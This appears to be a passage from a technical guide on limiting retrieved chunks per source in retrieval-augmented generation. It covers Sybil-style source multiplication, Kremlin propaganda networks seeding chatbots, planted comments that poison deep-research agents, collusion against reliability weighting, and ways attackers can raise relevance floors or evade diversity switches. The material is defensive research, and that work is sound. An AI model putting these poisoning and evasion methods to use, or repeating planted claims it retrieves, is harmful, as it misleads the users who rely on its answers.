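If other sources match the question, the limit still ensures that the context includes their chunks alongside the hostile one. This matters more when the chunks are put to a vote, because the hostile chunk then counts only once. A model that reads all the chunks together may still follow the hostile one if it is persuasive.

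### Many cheap identities

An attacker who wants more slots can register more sources. John Douceur named this the Sybil attack in a 2002 paper about computer networks that rely on many independent participants. He showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one participant can pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions about the attacker's resources.

A source limit has the same weakness because its bound grows with s. To fill K slots, an attacker needs K / c sources, rounded up. With K = 10, the attacker needs five sources at c = 2 and ten at c = 1. If each source is a web domain that costs $10 a year, the limit raises the cost of filling the whole context from $10 to $50 at c = 2, or $100 at c = 1.

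The attacker also has to make each site rank well enough to be retrieved. In web search, this may cost far more than the domain, but it costs almost nothing in a collection that accepts uploads from anyone and ranks them by embedding.

### Propaganda networks

The Pravda network is a single operation that republishes material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers on many sites that look independent. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, it had about 150 sites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. With a limit of two chunks per domain, any five of the sites could fill ten slots.

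How often they do so is unclear. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that chatbots repeated the network's narratives about a third of the time when asked about them. In a more recent investigation by the German broadcaster NDR, chatbots cited the network for only two of 30 questions, according to Centrum.cz's Czech article *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. The article also reports that the German-language site had published over 800,000 articles in three years, or roughly 730 a day, but averaged only 100 a day in June 2026.

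The two results are compatible because a chatbot can repeat a narrative without citing the network, if it retrieved the claim from another source or learned it in training, where a source limit has no effect. Neither figure shows how many context slots the network held, so they aren't evidence that the network succeeds in stuffing contexts.

A July 2026 report by Demos, a British think tank, tested a different operation, though the report is sometimes mentioned alongside these figures. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that the researchers took 50 claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned outlet that poses as a human rights group. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), they put the claims to five models in English, French and German and collected about 3,000 answers.

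| Response to the outlet's claims | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Endorsed them or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate | 16.6% |
| Discussed the subject without revealing the sanctioned source | 30.9% |
| Rejected or debunked them in some way | 52% |

Some of the models were small or older, such as GPT-4.1 Mini, which OpenAI has retired, so current chatbots may do better. Carl Miller, who led the research, calls manipulating what models retrieve from the internet "RAG poisoning" in *AI Manipulation*. Here, one outlet was enough without a second identity, so a source limit by domain or by owner would not have stopped the manipulation.

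Its claims were also too lurid for mainstream news to cover, so a search for them may find little honest text. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely mention. Each model gave 128 answers about false or contested claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 20%.

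One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. GDI says it had not. Claude noted that every report it found came from Russian state media quoting the Russian defence ministry. It had in effect traced several reports to one original source without any labels. When asked the same question eight times, Mistral sometimes stated the claim as fact and sometimes found no evidence for it.

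GDI also tried removing the hostile sources. With Claude, excluding 191 sites cut the number of answers whose search results included one of them from 30 to 1, out of 34. Nearly as many answers agreed with the claim in one condition as in the other (10 and 13), though the sample was too small to detect a modest effect. The test still suggests that a limit may do little on such subjects, where there is often no honest source to fill the freed slots.

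### Comments planted on trusted pages

An attacker doesn't need to build a source if an established one accepts contributions. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied agents that run many web searches and write a report with citations. Across 176 questions on 11 subjects, from restaurants to antivirus software, 17% to 23% of the pages that three open-source agents retrieved were ones that users can edit or comment on. The same few pages kept reappearing for differently worded questions.

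The Cornell Tech researchers simulated a comment of about 13 words recommending a product or business that doesn't exist. They inserted it into the search results inside their own system, so nothing appeared on the real web. Then they checked whether the finished report mentioned the invented name.

| Agent | Pages altered | Runs that retrieved the comment | Mentions, among those runs | Mentions, all runs |
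|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 1 | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| Co-STORM | 3 | 66.1% | 61.9% | 40.9% |
| STORM | 1 | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| STORM | 3 | 87.5% | 52.4% | 45.8% |
| OmniThink | 1 | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| OmniThink | 3 | 78.7% | 41.7% | 32.8% |

The study's headline figures, 38% to 51% for one page and 42% to 62% for three, include only runs in which a search returned the comment. Over all runs, the rates were 22% to 37% for one page and 33% to 46% for three. A mention is also easier to obtain than a wrong answer, because adding one invented restaurant to a list of real ones counts as a success even if the rest of the report is unchanged.

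The planted words made up 0.1% to 3.1% of the text the agents retrieved. When the agents read whole discussion threads instead of search snippets, a longer comment still made up under 4% of the text. Of the reports exposed to it, 30% to 53% mentioned the name. No limit on slots or tokens would catch a share this small.

A limit by site could reduce the advantage of using several pages if they were all on one site. At best, it would bring the rates for three pages down to those for one. The program would have to count across the whole session, because otherwise the site would get a new allowance with each search. A limit by author would count the comment separately from the rest of the page, but an attacker can open new accounts for free.

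ReliabilityRAG might also work poorly here. It checks for contradictions, and a made-up restaurant doesn't contradict a recommendation for a real one. Its preference for high-ranked documents could even help the attacker, since the comment inherits the rank the page had before the comment was added.

The researchers' own defences had mixed results. Blocking all eight user-content platforms stops the attack on those platforms but also discards honest advice, and in Co-STORM it cut the average number of pages per question from 12.5 to 10.2. A filter for unnatural text would have removed the wrong passages, because the planted comments were more fluent than real users' writing.

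### Wider units and costly identities

Grouping sources by owner is one defense against the Sybil attack. If every Pravda site carried the same owner label, 150 sites would share two slots. Investigators can supply the labels for large networks. A list such as GDI's could also be used this way, with the listed sites sharing one allowance instead of being excluded. But such a list only covers operations that somebody has already exposed.

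Another is to make identities expensive. An operator could give a separate allowance only to sources that staff have reviewed, or that have published for several years, and put all the others in one group with a shared limit of u chunks. If s now counts only the hostile sources that passed the check,

hostile slots ≤ min(K, c × s + u)

With K = 10, c = 2 and u = 2, an attacker's new domains can fill only two slots between them, even if there are a thousand. If the attacker also hacks one approved site, the total rises to four. Honest newcomers have to compete for the same two slots, and an attacker with enough new domains can crowd them out entirely. The check also doesn't help against a comment on an approved page, unless the program labels user comments separately from the site that hosts them.

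### Weighting sources by reliability

A source limit doesn't account for credibility. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) proposes RA-RAG, a system that gives each source one vote, weighted by the source's record. The system retrieves up to three documents from a source, has the model answer from those alone, and discards answers that the documents don't support. It then groups answers with the same meaning and picks the group with the greatest total weight.

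Nobody has to grade the sources by hand. The system puts a set of checking questions to every source and gives all N sources equal weight at first. It takes the winning answer to each question as correct, and calculates the share r of a source's answers that match the winners. The source's new weight is

weight = N × r − 1

The system then repeats the vote with the new weights until the weights stabilize. With nine sources, one that agrees with the outcome 90% of the time gets a weight of 7.1, while one that agrees 10% of the time gets −0.1 and has almost no effect on the vote.

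Consulting every source is slow, so RA-RAG checks sources from most to least reliable and stops once it finds four with relevant information. With 1,000 sources, this cut model calls per question from 1,000 to about nine, and accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

Hwang and colleagues ran a test with nine simulated sources and made between one and seven of them hostile. Hostile sources were correct 10% of the time, and the others 90%. The performance of an unweighted vote declined once more than four sources were hostile, while RA-RAG's declined much less. They also estimated the reliability of three real sources by checking their claims against Google News. The estimates for two politicians were 0.18 and 0.54, close to the 0.17 and 0.61 that fact-checkers' verdicts implied. For a social media account that posts breaking news, the estimate was 0.66 and the true figure was 0.74.

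The method depends on hostile sources not coordinating. Suppose five of nine sources belong to one attacker and give identical wrong answers to all checking questions. They win every vote in the first round, so each gets r = 1 and a weight of 8. The honest sources get r = 0 and a weight of −1, and the next round gives the same result. Collusion also defeated the copy detectors that Metales and colleagues tested. Limiting each owner's votes before estimating reliability would help if the operator knew who owned the sources.

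An attacker could also run a truthful site for years and lie about a single subject. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could similarly hack a reliable account and publish false claims before the system updates its estimates. They add that specialised subjects have too few other sources to check against. A fixed limit helps with the hacked account because it caps trusted and unknown sources alike at c chunks.

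## What source limits cost in answer quality

A source limit discards chunks from legitimate and malicious sources alike. If only one document contains the answer to a question, the limit may remove text the model needs. The loss in answer quality depends on how concentrated ordinary search results are in a few sources and on which chunks replace the discarded ones.

### Concentration in ordinary search results

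*Cartridges at Scale* counted how many documents the top chunks came from in four question sets, using chunks of 1,024 tokens. LongHealth asks about fictional patients' records, QuALITY about stories and essays, FinQA about company earnings reports, and TechQA about IBM support notes. If each document counts as a source, c = 1 keeps one chunk per document, so the number of documents equals the number of chunks left before any refilling.

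| Question set | Average document length (tokens) | Documents in top 5 chunks | Documents in top 10 chunks | Chunks c = 1 removes from the ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongHealth | 11,700 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| QuALITY | 5,713 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| FinQA | 1,026 | 5.0 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| TechQA | 1,509 | 4.9 | 8.1 | 1.9 |

Document length probably explains most of the difference. A typical FinQA report is about as long as one chunk, so a limit removes little. On LongHealth, a limit of c = 2 would keep roughly five to nine of the ten chunks, depending on how evenly they are spread across documents. The averages don't give an exact figure.

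The search method may matter too. *SAGE* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, reports 2.97 documents per top-five search for a keyword retriever and 1.98 for one built on a language model. Each figure is the total number of documents an agent found divided by its number of searches, so these figures are not directly comparable with those in the table.

### When a limit removes needed evidence

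LongHealth shows the problem a source limit causes when the answer is in one long document. Each question concerns one patient, and the collection has only 20 patients. With c = 1 and ten filled slots, the context would contain one chunk from each of ten patients' records. At most one chunk would concern the right patient, and it would cover about 9% of an average record. The others would contain similar medical facts about other people.

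Qwen3-8B answered 87% of these questions correctly when it had the whole record and 75% with the best text retrieval setting. The top ten chunks included text from the right record for about 97% of questions, so *Cartridges at Scale* attributes the gap to information lost in chunking. Text from other patients may also have contributed. The experiment had no source limit, but a limit of one chunk per record would leave even less of the right record in the prompt.

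Source limits can also lower answer quality when one source is authoritative. If somebody asks which expenses a tax authority allows, the authority's own guidance settles the question. Replacing three of its chunks with chunks from accountants' blogs adds sources but may introduce outdated rules.

The third case is an argument that runs across adjacent chunks. Suppose a court judgment states a rule in one chunk, restates it in the next, and then gives an exception that uses few of the question's words. The exception might rank fourth among the judgment's chunks. A limit of two would keep both statements of the rule and drop the exception, so the model could give a confident wrong answer with no sign that anything was missing. If r is the rank, among its source's chunks, of the lowest-scoring chunk the answer needs, the limit keeps all the evidence from that source only when

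c ≥ r

Repetition within a document only partly protects against losing a needed fact when a source limit excludes a passage. In the study of long PDF files described earlier, the needed fact appeared elsewhere in the same document for only about one question in five.

Chunk size also affects what a limit removes. *Rethinking Chunk Size For Long-Document Retrieval* (2025) found that chunks of 64 to 128 tokens worked best for short factual answers, while descriptive or technical answers needed 512 to 1,024. A limit of two chunks per source allows each source 128 tokens at the smallest of these sizes and 2,048 at the largest, so an operator who changes the chunk size should reconsider the limit.

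### What source diversity adds

The best reason to accept these losses is Ross and colleagues' earlier result that different documents improve accuracy while copies hardly do. Five documents from different genres raised accuracy over a single document by 24 percentage points for the smallest model tested and by 11 for the largest, which has 12 billion parameters.

More than half of the gain came from the second document.

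| Documents from different genres | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.6% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 80.8% | 75.9% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 77.9% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 78.7% |
| 5 | 87.8% | 80.1% |

The gain also held when no document contained the answer's words together. On 252 such questions, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 42% with one document to 65% with five different ones. With five paraphrases it was 48%, which was not significantly better than with one document.

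These figures probably overstate what a source limit would achieve, because the researchers had checked that every document contained enough information to answer the question. In a working system, the chunks that replace the dropped ones may not contain enough.

Brouillette and colleagues tested a more realistic pool of candidates, including many unhelpful ones. They used maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which favors dissimilar text and ignores source labels. Both question sets in the table below require facts from more than one document. The researchers ran each test on the original pool and on one with many near-copies, made by shuffling the sentences of existing passages. The table shows the percentage of Qwen3.8-27B's answers that exactly matched the correct one.

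| Selection | HotpotQA, original | HotpotQA, many copies | 2WikiMultiHopQA, original | 2WikiMultiHopQA, many copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ranking | 50.8 | 41.7 | 63.4 | 49.5 |
| MMR, λ = 0.7 | 47.6 | 47.8 | 59.3 | 55.5 |
| MMR only when results are repetitive | 50.8 | 47.8 | 63.4 | 55.4 |

MMR lowered scores by three to four points when the pool had little repetition and raised them by about six when it had a lot. On SciFact, where 92% of questions have one relevant document, MMR did not significantly change retrieval results at any level of copying.

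A limit of one chunk per article might have done better than MMR on HotpotQA. It would have removed nothing from the original pool, where each passage came from a different article. In the pool with copies, every copy kept its article's label, so the limit would have restored nearly the same five articles and probably most of the lost accuracy. This is an inference, and it depends on the copies being labeled correctly.

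Wang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity Enhances an LLM's Performance in RAG and Long-context Task*, compared MMR with plain ranking both within one document and across many. They selected sentences making up 10% of the text for single documents, and chunks totalling up to 20,000 tokens for collections. The table shows how often the correct answer appeared in the selected text and in GPT-4's response.

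| Question set | Searched | In selected text, plain | In selected text, MMR | In response, plain | In response, MMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | One document | 58.6% | 63.2% | 51.7% | 57.3% |
| Natural Questions | Many | 68.5% | 69.8% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| NarrativeQA | One document | 21.0% | 24.1% | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| NarrativeQA | Many | 6.7% | 15.9% | 8.2% | 10.4% |
| TriviaQA | One document | 71.6% | 74.0% | 76.0% | 76.2% |
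| TriviaQA | Many | 74.0% | 82.2% | 72.4% | 73.1% |

The largest improvements in the selected text improved the responses only slightly. On TriviaQA, GPT-4 could probably answer many questions from memory. Tuning MMR separately for each question set may have inflated its results.

MMR helped even within a single document, where source diversity is impossible, so a simple change might improve a source limit. A program could use MMR to choose c chunks from a source that differ from one another, instead of keeping the c highest-scoring chunks, which may overlap. A long report could then contribute more distinct information without taking more slots.

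Studies differ on whether diversity-aware methods help more with one long document than with many. *Constrained Dominant Sets for Multimodal Document Question Answering* (2026) tested another such method on documents with text and images, and found smaller gains on single long documents than on questions with several candidate documents.

### Weak sources and false balance

One objection to a source limit is that it forces variety even when good sources agree or only one good source exists. The freed slots may go to weaker sources, and a fringe claim may look as well supported as an established one.

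Suppose somebody asks whether a vaccine causes an illness. Four of the top five chunks come from a health agency's review of 50 studies, and the fifth comes from a campaigner's website, which has no other matching chunks.

| Rule | Agency | Campaigner | Other sources | Campaigner's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ranking | 4 | 1 | 0 | 20% |
| c = 2, slots refilled | 2 | 1 | 2 | 20% |
| c = 2, slots left empty | 2 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
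| c = 1, slots left empty | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

A source limit can bring in text that barely matches the question. The usual way to prevent this is to set a relevance floor, a minimum score for entering the prompt, and to leave slots empty when nothing else passes it. Brouillette and colleagues cite earlier studies in which related passages that lacked the answer did the most harm, which supports leaving a slot empty rather than filling it with a weak match.

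But the reply only partly answers the objection. The campaigner's page may match the question very well because it is about that claim. A relevance score doesn't measure reliability, so the page passes the floor, and leaving other slots empty increases its share of the context. The limit also treats the agency's review as one source even though it draws on 50 studies. If those studies are independent, this is a false merge, and giving the page and the review equal slots misrepresents the evidence.

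A weak source can be less useful even when it is accurate. The models that Ross and colleagues tested did much worse with social media posts than with encyclopedia articles, although both contained the answer. A limit that replaces encyclopedia text with posts could therefore lower answer accuracy even if the posts contain no false claims.

Selecting for dissimilar text doesn't replace balance either. Brouillette and colleagues tested this approach, using MMR, on ArguAna, where the task is to find the best counter-argument to a given argument. Plain ranking scored 38.3 out of 100 on ranking quality, while MMR with λ = 0.5 scored 0.2. A good counter-argument discusses the same subject in similar terms, so MMR replaced it with less relevant text.

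If an operator sets the floor at 85% of the best score so that it adapts to each question, an attacker can raise it. A planted chunk that scores 0.98 raises the floor to 0.83, which may exclude legitimate chunks that would otherwise have entered. If those slots stay empty, the chunks the attacker is allowed could make up the whole context. A fixed floor, tested on ordinary questions with the embedding model in use, avoids this.

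### Choosing c by type of question

When all K slots are full, a limit of c slots per source guarantees at least K / c sources, rounded up. With K = 5, c = 3 guarantees two sources, c = 2 guarantees three and c = 1 guarantees five. Results from Ross and colleagues suggest that two useful sources can provide over half the benefit of five, so c = 3 may be enough for accuracy. But it lets one hostile source fill three of the five slots. Two is the highest limit that prevents any source from holding a majority of five full slots.

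The selective method in the earlier table avoids applying MMR where it isn't needed. Brouillette and colleagues calculate an effective number of distinct documents from the similarity of the top K chunks. It is 1 when all the chunks are identical and K when they are unrelated. The system uses MMR if this value is below h, the number of pieces of evidence the question needs, and otherwise keeps the plain ranking. This rule switched MMR on for 0.7% of questions on the original HotpotQA pool and 93% on the pool with the most copies. The researchers took h from the answer key and did not test the rule with estimated values.

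Using this rule to switch a source limit on would be risky. Five near-copies with a similarity of .95 have an effective number of about 1.25, so a rule with h = 2 would switch the limit on. If an attacker rewords them until their similarity is .60, the number rises to about 2.9 and the limit stays off. Counting source labels instead would give 1 in both cases. The rule also never switches the limit on when h = 1, so an attacker could fill the context for any question that seems to need only one piece of evidence.

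If a user asks about a particular contract, searching only that contract is safer than removing the limit from the whole collection. The contract can then fill every slot, and no text from other sources can be retrieved. The program should identify the document by a verified file identifier, because an attacker could upload a file with the same title. Hostile text already inside the contract would still reach the model.

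### Exempting vetted sources

An operator can instead give approved sources a higher limit on every question. This suits official manuals, laws and patient records. It also reduces false balance, because a health agency's review can fill more of the context than a campaigner's page.

An unlimited exemption removes the slot bound for that source. If an attacker edits one approved page, its text can fill the whole context. A higher limit is safer. If ordinary sources get c chunks, vetted sources get a, and the attacker controls s ordinary sources and v vetted ones, then

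hostile slots ≤ min(K, c × s + a × v)

With K = 10, c = 2 and a = 6, an attacker who controls one vetted source can fill six of the ten slots, leaving four for other sources. If no other source qualifies, the operator should leave those four empty, because filling them from the vetted source would exceed the six-slot limit.

Approval should also depend on the subject. A manufacturer's manual is the right authority on how to reset a machine, but the manufacturer has an interest in what people read about the machine's safety. User comments on an approved page need separate labels and the ordinary limit, because otherwise anyone who can comment gets the larger allowance.

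### Merging chunks and adding neighbours

Merging a source's chunks into one record keeps evidence that a limit would drop. This record can be a cartridge, which is a trained, compressed version of a document that a program loads directly into the model's working memory. The program loads the cartridge once, however many of the document's chunks match, so each source has one record that keeps information from the whole document.

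On LongHealth, *Cartridges at Scale* matched the best text retrieval result of 75.4% with 2,673 tokens instead of 9,860. In *Where Should a Document Live*, accuracy with cartridges rose from 70.8% to 83.2% as the number of chunks retrieved increased from one to ten, probably because the right patient's record was included more often. Accuracy with Compaction, another compression method, fell from 72.9% to 56.3% over the same range. One record per source can therefore work well, depending on how the system builds and combines the records.

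Ordinary text can also be merged without training. When the pieces come from one document, their order affects answer quality. On Natural Questions, Wang, Bi and colleagues used MMR to select sentences, keeping 20% of each document. They got correct answers in 67.9% of responses when they kept the sentences in their original order and 64.4% when they sorted them by score.

Merging passages into one record gives an attacker more room to make a case, so each record needs a token limit. Merging can also attribute a planted comment to the publisher by combining it with the article above it. Keeping comments in a separate record prevents this. Compressed records are harder to inspect. *Cartridges at Scale* warns that sensitive content in them may be difficult to find or remove, and the same is presumably true of planted text.

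Neighbour expansion is more selective. The program chooses a chunk under the source limit and then adds the text on either side, to include any exception or definition that falls just outside the best match. *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026) describes a related method, "small2big", which matches a 128-token segment and returns the 256-token chunk that contains it.

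Lim and colleagues combined neighbour expansion with the selection of distinct documents. With Llama-3.1-8B, their system raised the average score on three sets of questions from 41.8 to 44.2. Scores rose by 4.9 points on HotpotQA and 3.7 on MuSiQue but fell by 1.5 on 2WikiMultihopQA. The system also searched summaries instead of the original chunks, so these results don't isolate the effect of neighbour expansion.

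Expanding each retrieved chunk to include one neighbour on each side can take five 400-token chunks from 2,000 tokens in total to as many as 6,000. It also adds text that the retriever never matched to the question, so hostile material can enter beside a harmless chunk. The program should apply its safety checks and per-source token limit after expansion.

### Starting settings

The following settings are a reasonable starting point for K = 5, though no experiment has tested them as a set.

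| Situation | Setting |
|---|---|
| The user names a document | Search only that verified document and lift the limit |
| An official manual covers a procedure | Allow the manual three chunks, add neighbours and keep two slots for other sources |
| The question concerns a disputed fact in an open collection | Use c = 1, add neighbours and leave unmatched slots empty |
| The user wants an overview | Use c = 2 and choose dissimilar chunks within each source |
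| The program cannot classify the question | Use c = 2 and a fixed relevance floor |

The last row matters for security because if an unclear question switched the limit off, every classification failure would let an attacker fill the whole context. An operator should also test the settings on ordinary questions and check whether the final text contains the answer. Checking only whether the right document appears would miss the main loss in answer quality, because a limit can keep the document's name in the results while dropping the chunk that contains the answer.
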